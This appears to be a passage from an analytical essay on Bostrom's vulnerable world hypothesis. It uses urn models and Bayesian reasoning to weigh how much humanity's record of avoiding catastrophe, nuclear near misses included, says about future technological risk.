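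To use any of these models for Bostrom's question, we would have to decide separately how likely each new kind is to be deadly, which is hard for kinds nobody has thought of. In 1850, for example, nobody could have put a probability on a bomb made from glass, metal and a battery. Loreto and colleagues quote Zabell on this problem of "unanticipated knowledge", which arises when we observe something whose existence we had not suspected.

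### Balls that change color

A reader of Bostrom's paper objected that the urn makes disaster look inevitable, and proposed that drawing some white balls lightens the dark ones still inside. The reader gave the example of medical advances over the past century, which have lowered the risk of a pandemic caused by people.

Suppose that the ten-ball urn with one black ball, from the start of this report, also contains a protective white ball that makes the black one harmless if drawn before it. The chance of five safe draws rises from 1/2 to 11/18, because the black ball may have come out after the protective ball. The Bayes factor for the all-white urn falls from 2 to 1.6, so the clean record is weaker evidence against a black ball. But if the two urns were equally likely at first, the chance that a black ball will come out in the future while still dangerous falls from 33 to 7 per cent.

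Balls that people have already drawn can also change color. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability can close if an affordable defense becomes available or if people lose the technology that the dangerous method needs. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable.

An invention that was harmless when drawn can also become dangerous later. Nielsen once thought that the laws of physics and a civilization's technology determined whether there was a simple recipe for ruin, but he now thinks it also depends on contingent facts about the world. For example, whether a microbe causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it. A virus that is harmless while most people are immune could become deadly after a few generations without exposure.

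New inventions can have the same effect on old ones. Nuclear strategists widely credit missile submarines with making the Cold War more stable, because neither side could expect to destroy the other's submarines in a first strike. A cheap way to track submarines wouldn't kill anyone by itself, but it could turn existing nuclear weapons from gray to black. Bostrom also suggests that if new technology made land or raw materials much more valuable, conquest could become profitable again and large wars more likely.

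Some risk would therefore remain even if we stopped inventing things. Suppose people have used 1,000 inventions for 100 years each and none has turned black. If we treat each year of each invention as a separate draw, Laplace's rule gives about a 1 per cent chance that one of them will turn black next year.

### Choosing the order

Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies or natural dangers. He argues that this would be worthwhile even if people were bound to develop every possible technology eventually, because the order would still matter. Ideally a defense comes before the weapon it protects against, and otherwise as soon after it as possible. If the chance of disaster is 10 per cent a year until the defense arrives, civilization has a 12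 per cent chance of surviving a gap of 20 years and a 59 per cent chance of surviving one of five. Delaying dangerous inventions can also help if civilization is getting better at handling them.

Bostrom notes that the principle doesn't really make sense in the original urn, because nobody can choose to draw the protective ball first if every color comes as a complete surprise. Choosing requires some clue, such as a ball's texture or a string that ties it to another ball whose color we know. He thinks some cases are clear enough to guide the choice. He advises against work on bioweapons and on using lasers to enrich uranium. Laser enrichment could make nuclear bombs easier to build and would probably cut the price of nuclear power only slightly. He would be cautious about machines that synthesize DNA, and he favors better monitoring of disease outbreaks and better ways to detect secret weapons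 programs.

Nielsen worries mainly about incentives. Everybody benefits from a safer world whether or not they paid for it, so markets supply too little safety. He wants people to have self-interested reasons to develop protective technologies, and one of his suggestions is to tax technologies that harm others. But he points out a significant difference between harms that have already happened, which could be taxed now, and harms that might happen later, such as those from a black ball nobody has drawn.

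Bostrom treats the principle as a way to buy time. He doesn't think it could solve a lasting vulnerability, because some defenses may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop, and destruction may still be easier than defense even when technology is fully mature.

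## Have we been lucky?

Bostrom says that humanity has avoided black balls through luck, not care or wisdom. But we could have been lucky in several ways, which have different implications for what the urn holds. The urn may have contained black balls that we happened not to draw. We may have drawn balls that, for all anybody knew, could have been black but weren't. Or we may have drawn a dangerous ball and survived it.

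### Missing a black ball

We were lucky to miss the black balls only if the urn holds some, which would make the vulnerable world hypothesis true. After the player drew five white balls from the ten-ball urn, the chance that they had been lucky to miss a black ball was 1/3, because that was the chance that the urn held one. Calling the draws lucky assumes that there is a black ball, so we can't use our luck as evidence for one.

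If we would have needed a lot of luck to miss the black balls, never having drawn one is evidence that the urn doesn't contain any. If people have drawn half the balls from an urn that started with ten black ones, they had only about one chance in 1,000 of missing all ten. People who believe in black balls have a stronger case if they claim that we needed little luck, either because black balls are rare or because we have only recently come within reach of them.

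Engler and Fischer (2024), in *Drawing blanks and winning*, assess the risk from invention assuming the hypothesis is correct. Their question is worth asking, but an estimate that assumes the urn contains a black ball can't help show that it does.

Bostrom may only mean that our conduct doesn't deserve the credit for our never having drawn a black ball. Someone who runs across a road without looking is careless even if there is no traffic. Likewise, people have drawn balls from the urn without knowing their color, and they would have done the same if some had been black. On this reading his remark about luck is fair, but it describes how people have drawn and isn't evidence about what the urn contains.

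### A bomb that turned out to be hard to make

Bostrom also writes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. We can accept this without believing that the urn holds any black balls. The laws of physics were the same before and after Szilard's walk, so we can only have been lucky relative to what he knew, which did not rule out an easy bomb.

Physicists faced a similar uncertainty in 1942, when Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might set off a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen. The first nuclear test confirmed it in 1945. Nine years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, and got 15. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute,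 but the other one released even more energy. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that this calculation went wrong and not the one about the atmosphere.

These cases do give us a reason not to set the prior for the vulnerable world hypothesis too low. They show that experts can be unsure how dangerous an invention is, or sure and mistaken, until they try it. How much this should raise the prior depends on how likely the bad outcome was. Suppose the future holds ten more inventions as uncertain as the atomic bomb was in 1933. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of being black, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance, it is 1 per cent. The atomic bomb hardly helps us choose between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1,000, because the fact that it was hard to make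 favors the lower chance by a Bayes factor of only 1.05.

### Surviving a dangerous ball

We can directly observe that we are still here, but not the color of each ball. If we can survive a dangerous ball by luck, our survival doesn't prove that we haven't drawn one.

Suppose again that a coin toss decides between two urns of ten balls. One has only white balls. The other has nine white balls and one dangerous ball, which has a 50% chance of destroying civilization if somebody draws it. People draw five balls without seeing the colors, and afterwards they know only that they are still alive.

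They were certain to survive with the all-white urn. With the other urn, there was a 1/2 chance that the dangerous ball would stay inside, and a 1/4 chance that it would come out and they would survive it. That makes 3/4 in total, so the Bayes factor for the all-white urn is 4/3. It would have been 2 if they had seen five white balls. Their probabilities are now:

- 4/7 that there was never a dangerous ball
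- 2/7 that there is one and it is still in the urn
- 1/7 that they drew it and survived

The table shows how these figures change with the chance of surviving the dangerous ball.

| Chance of surviving the dangerous ball | No dangerous ball | Still in the urn | Drawn and survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 per cent | 33 per cent | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 66 per cent | 33 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 57 per cent | 29 per cent | 14 per cent |
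| 90 per cent | 51 per cent | 26 per cent | 23 per cent |

Bostrom's black balls make devastation "extremely likely", so they belong near the top of the table, where it is improbable that we have drawn one and survived. This kind of luck matters mainly for dark gray balls, and it is unlikely to last if a ball stays dangerous after people draw it. If the ball in the example had an even chance of destroying civilization in each generation, civilization would have only about one chance in 1,000 of surviving ten generations.

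### How close did nuclear weapons come?

Nuclear weapons are the obvious candidate for a dangerous ball that we have drawn and so far survived. Bostrom calls them a gray ball, but he notes that scholars disagree about how much luck it took to get through the Cold War. He cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites President Kennedy, who believed the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would lead to nuclear war was between one in three and one in two. But he reports that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

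The estimate comes from Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013), which starts with the Cuban crisis. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had put the chance of war at 1 per cent. Lundgren took the midpoint between Bundy's figure and Kennedy's, which is 21.3 per cent. He then assumed that war would have needed a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would lead to nuclear war. Because there was no such provocation in 1962, he lowered the estimate to 11.5 per cent.

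Most of that reduction came from knowing how the crisis went rather than from having survived it. Under Lundgren's assumptions, somebody who knew only that there had been no nuclear war would have lowered the estimate from 21.3 to 17.8 per cent. Historians can study near misses for partial evidence of a ball's color, so we can learn more from the nuclear record than from survival alone.

Lundgren assumed that all the other crises of the Cold War together carried as much risk as one more Cuban crisis, which gave a total of 14.3 per cent. He then estimated the risk from false alarms and accidents. The most influential case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching in September 1983. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence. Lundgren still counted this as the one time either side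 had mistaken a mishap for an attack, because he blamed the Soviet system for producing the alarm. That put the risk of war from mishaps during the Cold War at 34.9 per cent. Without the Petrov case, it would have been 14.6 per cent.

Lundgren put the probability of nuclear war from crises and mishaps together at 44.3 per cent for the Cold War, or about 1.3 per cent a year. Lundgren's headline figure of more than 50 per cent covers 66 years and includes conventional wars that turn nuclear, so it isn't quite the Cold War figure that Bostrom's summary suggests. These estimates already take into account that no nuclear war happened. Many of the other inputs are Lundgren's own judgments, such as the 50 per cent chance that a provocation would lead to war.

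He also left out several routes to war, including an unauthorized launch. Bostrom mentions that during the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the coup's leaders at one point held all three Soviet nuclear briefcases.

Our survival does little to settle the disagreement between Kennedy and Bundy. If the chance of war in 1962 was 41.7 per cent, the middle of Kennedy's range, the chance of peace was 58.3 per cent. On Bundy's figure, it was 99 per cent. Peace was therefore 1.7 times as likely on Bundy's figure as on Kennedy's, and someone who found the two equally credible at first should now give Bundy's view a probability of 63 per cent. Waltz and Mueller could be right that nuclear war was always very unlikely, but the absence of war is only weak support for their view.

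Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that we cannot judge between subjective estimates like these, and so cannot combine them. If so, there is no particular reason to trust Lundgren's midpoint between Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates. More recently, the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) suggests that forecasting could, in theory, estimate the overall risk of nuclear conflict.

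The color we give nuclear weapons also depends on how long we expect to keep them. If the risk stayed at 1.3 per cent a year, the chance of nuclear war within 300 years would be 98 per cent. If such a war devastated civilization, nuclear weapons would be a slow black ball. At the same rate, the chance of getting from 1945 to today without a nuclear war would still be about one in three. But the rate has probably not been constant. Bostrom writes that before the mid-1960s, when both sides acquired forces that could survive an attack, American war plans leaned more toward striking first in a crisis.

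### Is the world vulnerable or friendly?

We can't infer from the clean record how much luck we needed unless we first decide how likely black balls were. Authors who agree about the record therefore reach different conclusions about the urn.

Bostrom leaves the question open but thinks nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false. If "confident" means more than 90 per cent sure, the hypothesis must still have a probability of at least 10 per cent after we have drawn no black balls. Suppose we have drawn 1,000 balls from an urn of 10,000. If the only alternative to a safe urn is one with a single black ball, a prior of 11 per cent for that alternative is enough. If the alternative is an urn with a hundred black balls, the prior must be about 99.98 per cent. Bostrom's position is therefore easiest to defend if black balls are rare or have only recently become possible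 to draw.

Nielsen calls the rival view the *Friendly World Hypothesis*. It holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if the world stays in the semi-anarchic condition. He chose not to define it as the exact negation of Bostrom's hypothesis because he wanted a position that was interesting in itself, with a continuum of views between the two.

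As a result, both hypotheses could be true. Suppose that some future invention is bound to kill a fifth of humanity but couldn't end civilization. That would make Bostrom's hypothesis true, since he counts the death of 15 per cent of people as devastation, but it wouldn't contradict Nielsen's. A person can also reject the Friendly World Hypothesis without accepting Bostrom's. Someone who sees a 30 per cent chance of a civilization-ending black ball doesn't think one is extremely unlikely, but still expects that there isn't one.

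Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and that taking the alternative seriously has made him doubt whether open and aggressive basic research should continue forever. He calls the friendly view the incumbent position and says many technology enthusiasts treat it as obvious. He argues that it made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the science of the last hundred years should make us consider that it may be wrong. When he asked people whether cheap and simple recipes for catastrophe are possible, he expected a yes or no, but some didn't want to engage with the question and so kept the incumbent position without having to defend it.

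The clean record is weak support for that position. If an urn has a 50 per cent chance of containing a single black ball, safely drawing a tenth of the balls lowers that chance only to 47 per cent. Anyone who calls a black ball extremely unlikely must have thought so already or have a reason other than the record.

Nielsen suspects that such beliefs depend a good deal on people's training. Physicists, chemists and biologists learn from repeated experience that simple rules can have startling results, such as fire or nuclear chain reactions. Economists and security experts bring other intuitions. He says many of the firmest believers in danger from superintelligent AI get their intuitions from science fiction, and he warns that plausible stories are often false. He thinks the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, but that knowledge can still make it more or less plausible.

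He applies the same question to AI, where he thinks disagreement over friendly and vulnerable worlds underlies many disputes about existential risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence is the raw power it would give people and the lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, rather than the possibility that it escapes control. In a passage of that essay quoted in Interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025), he writes that systems built to find helpful truths will inevitably uncover dangerous ones nearby, and might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never discovered. Superintelligence would speed up drawing from the urn, so a long safe history would be a weaker guide to what people are about to draw.

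### Does every black ball have an antidote?

One critic of Bostrom accepts that there may be black balls. He compares us to a turkey that grows more confident with every day the farmer feeds it and is most confident just before the farmer kills it. But he also estimates that people have made more than 500 million draws, and infers that black balls must be extremely rare. With so many white balls for each black one, he thinks every black ball almost certainly has an antidote, a white ball that makes it harmless. He concludes that people should draw faster and more widely, so that antidotes arrive in time.

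The rarity of black balls doesn't support this step. Millions of safe inventions, such as new recipes and better chairs, could exist without any of them protecting against a particular weapon.

Even if every black ball had an antidote, the order in which people drew them would still matter. If people draw balls one at a time and at random, the antidote comes first only half the time. With ten such pairs, the chance that every antidote comes before its black ball is about 1 in 1,000. Drawing several balls at once helps, because a black ball and its antidote may come out together, but drawing a tenth of the urn at a time would raise the chance of being safe from one black ball only from 50 to 55 per cent. Another reader replied that even drawing both together wouldn't guarantee safety, since a weapon may need to work only once in one place, whereas a defense may have to work everywhere.

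The critic also argues that faster progress would shorten the time between a black ball and its antidote. This is his stronger argument, if a black ball leaves people some time to respond.

### Has the risk always been high?

People also disagree about how the risk changes over time. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examines the view that existential risk this century is very high, say 20 per cent. Toby Ord, for example, puts the risk by 2100 at one in six. The median estimate from a 2008 conference in Oxford was a 19 per cent chance of human extinction by the same date. Thorstad points out that if the risk stayed at 20 per cent in every century, we could expect only four more centuries. Anyone who thinks the risk is high and expects a vast future has to believe in what he calls the *time of perils*, a dangerous period after which the risk falls to a very low level.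 He argues that there isn't good support for this belief.

In an online debate about his work, one participant replied that the time of perils is no more surprising than the alternatives. If the risk is high now, it may always have been high, or it may have risen recently and could either stay high or fall later. The participant dismissed the first possibility because only extraordinary luck or anthropic reasoning of the kind behind the anthropic shadow could then explain our existence.

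If the risk had always been 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving 6,000 years of civilization would be about 1 in 650,000, and the chance of surviving the 300,000 years of our species about 1 in 10²⁹¹. Our existence all but rules out a risk that was always this high, unless we divide by the chance of survival, as defenders of the anthropic shadow do.

A recent rise in the risk is much harder to rule out. If the risk was negligible until 1945 and has been 20 per cent a century since then, we had an 83 per cent chance of reaching 2026. Our survival since 1945 is therefore only 1.2 times as likely if the risk has been negligible as if it has been 20 per cent a century. Someone who thinks the danger is recent doesn't need to claim that we have been especially lucky.
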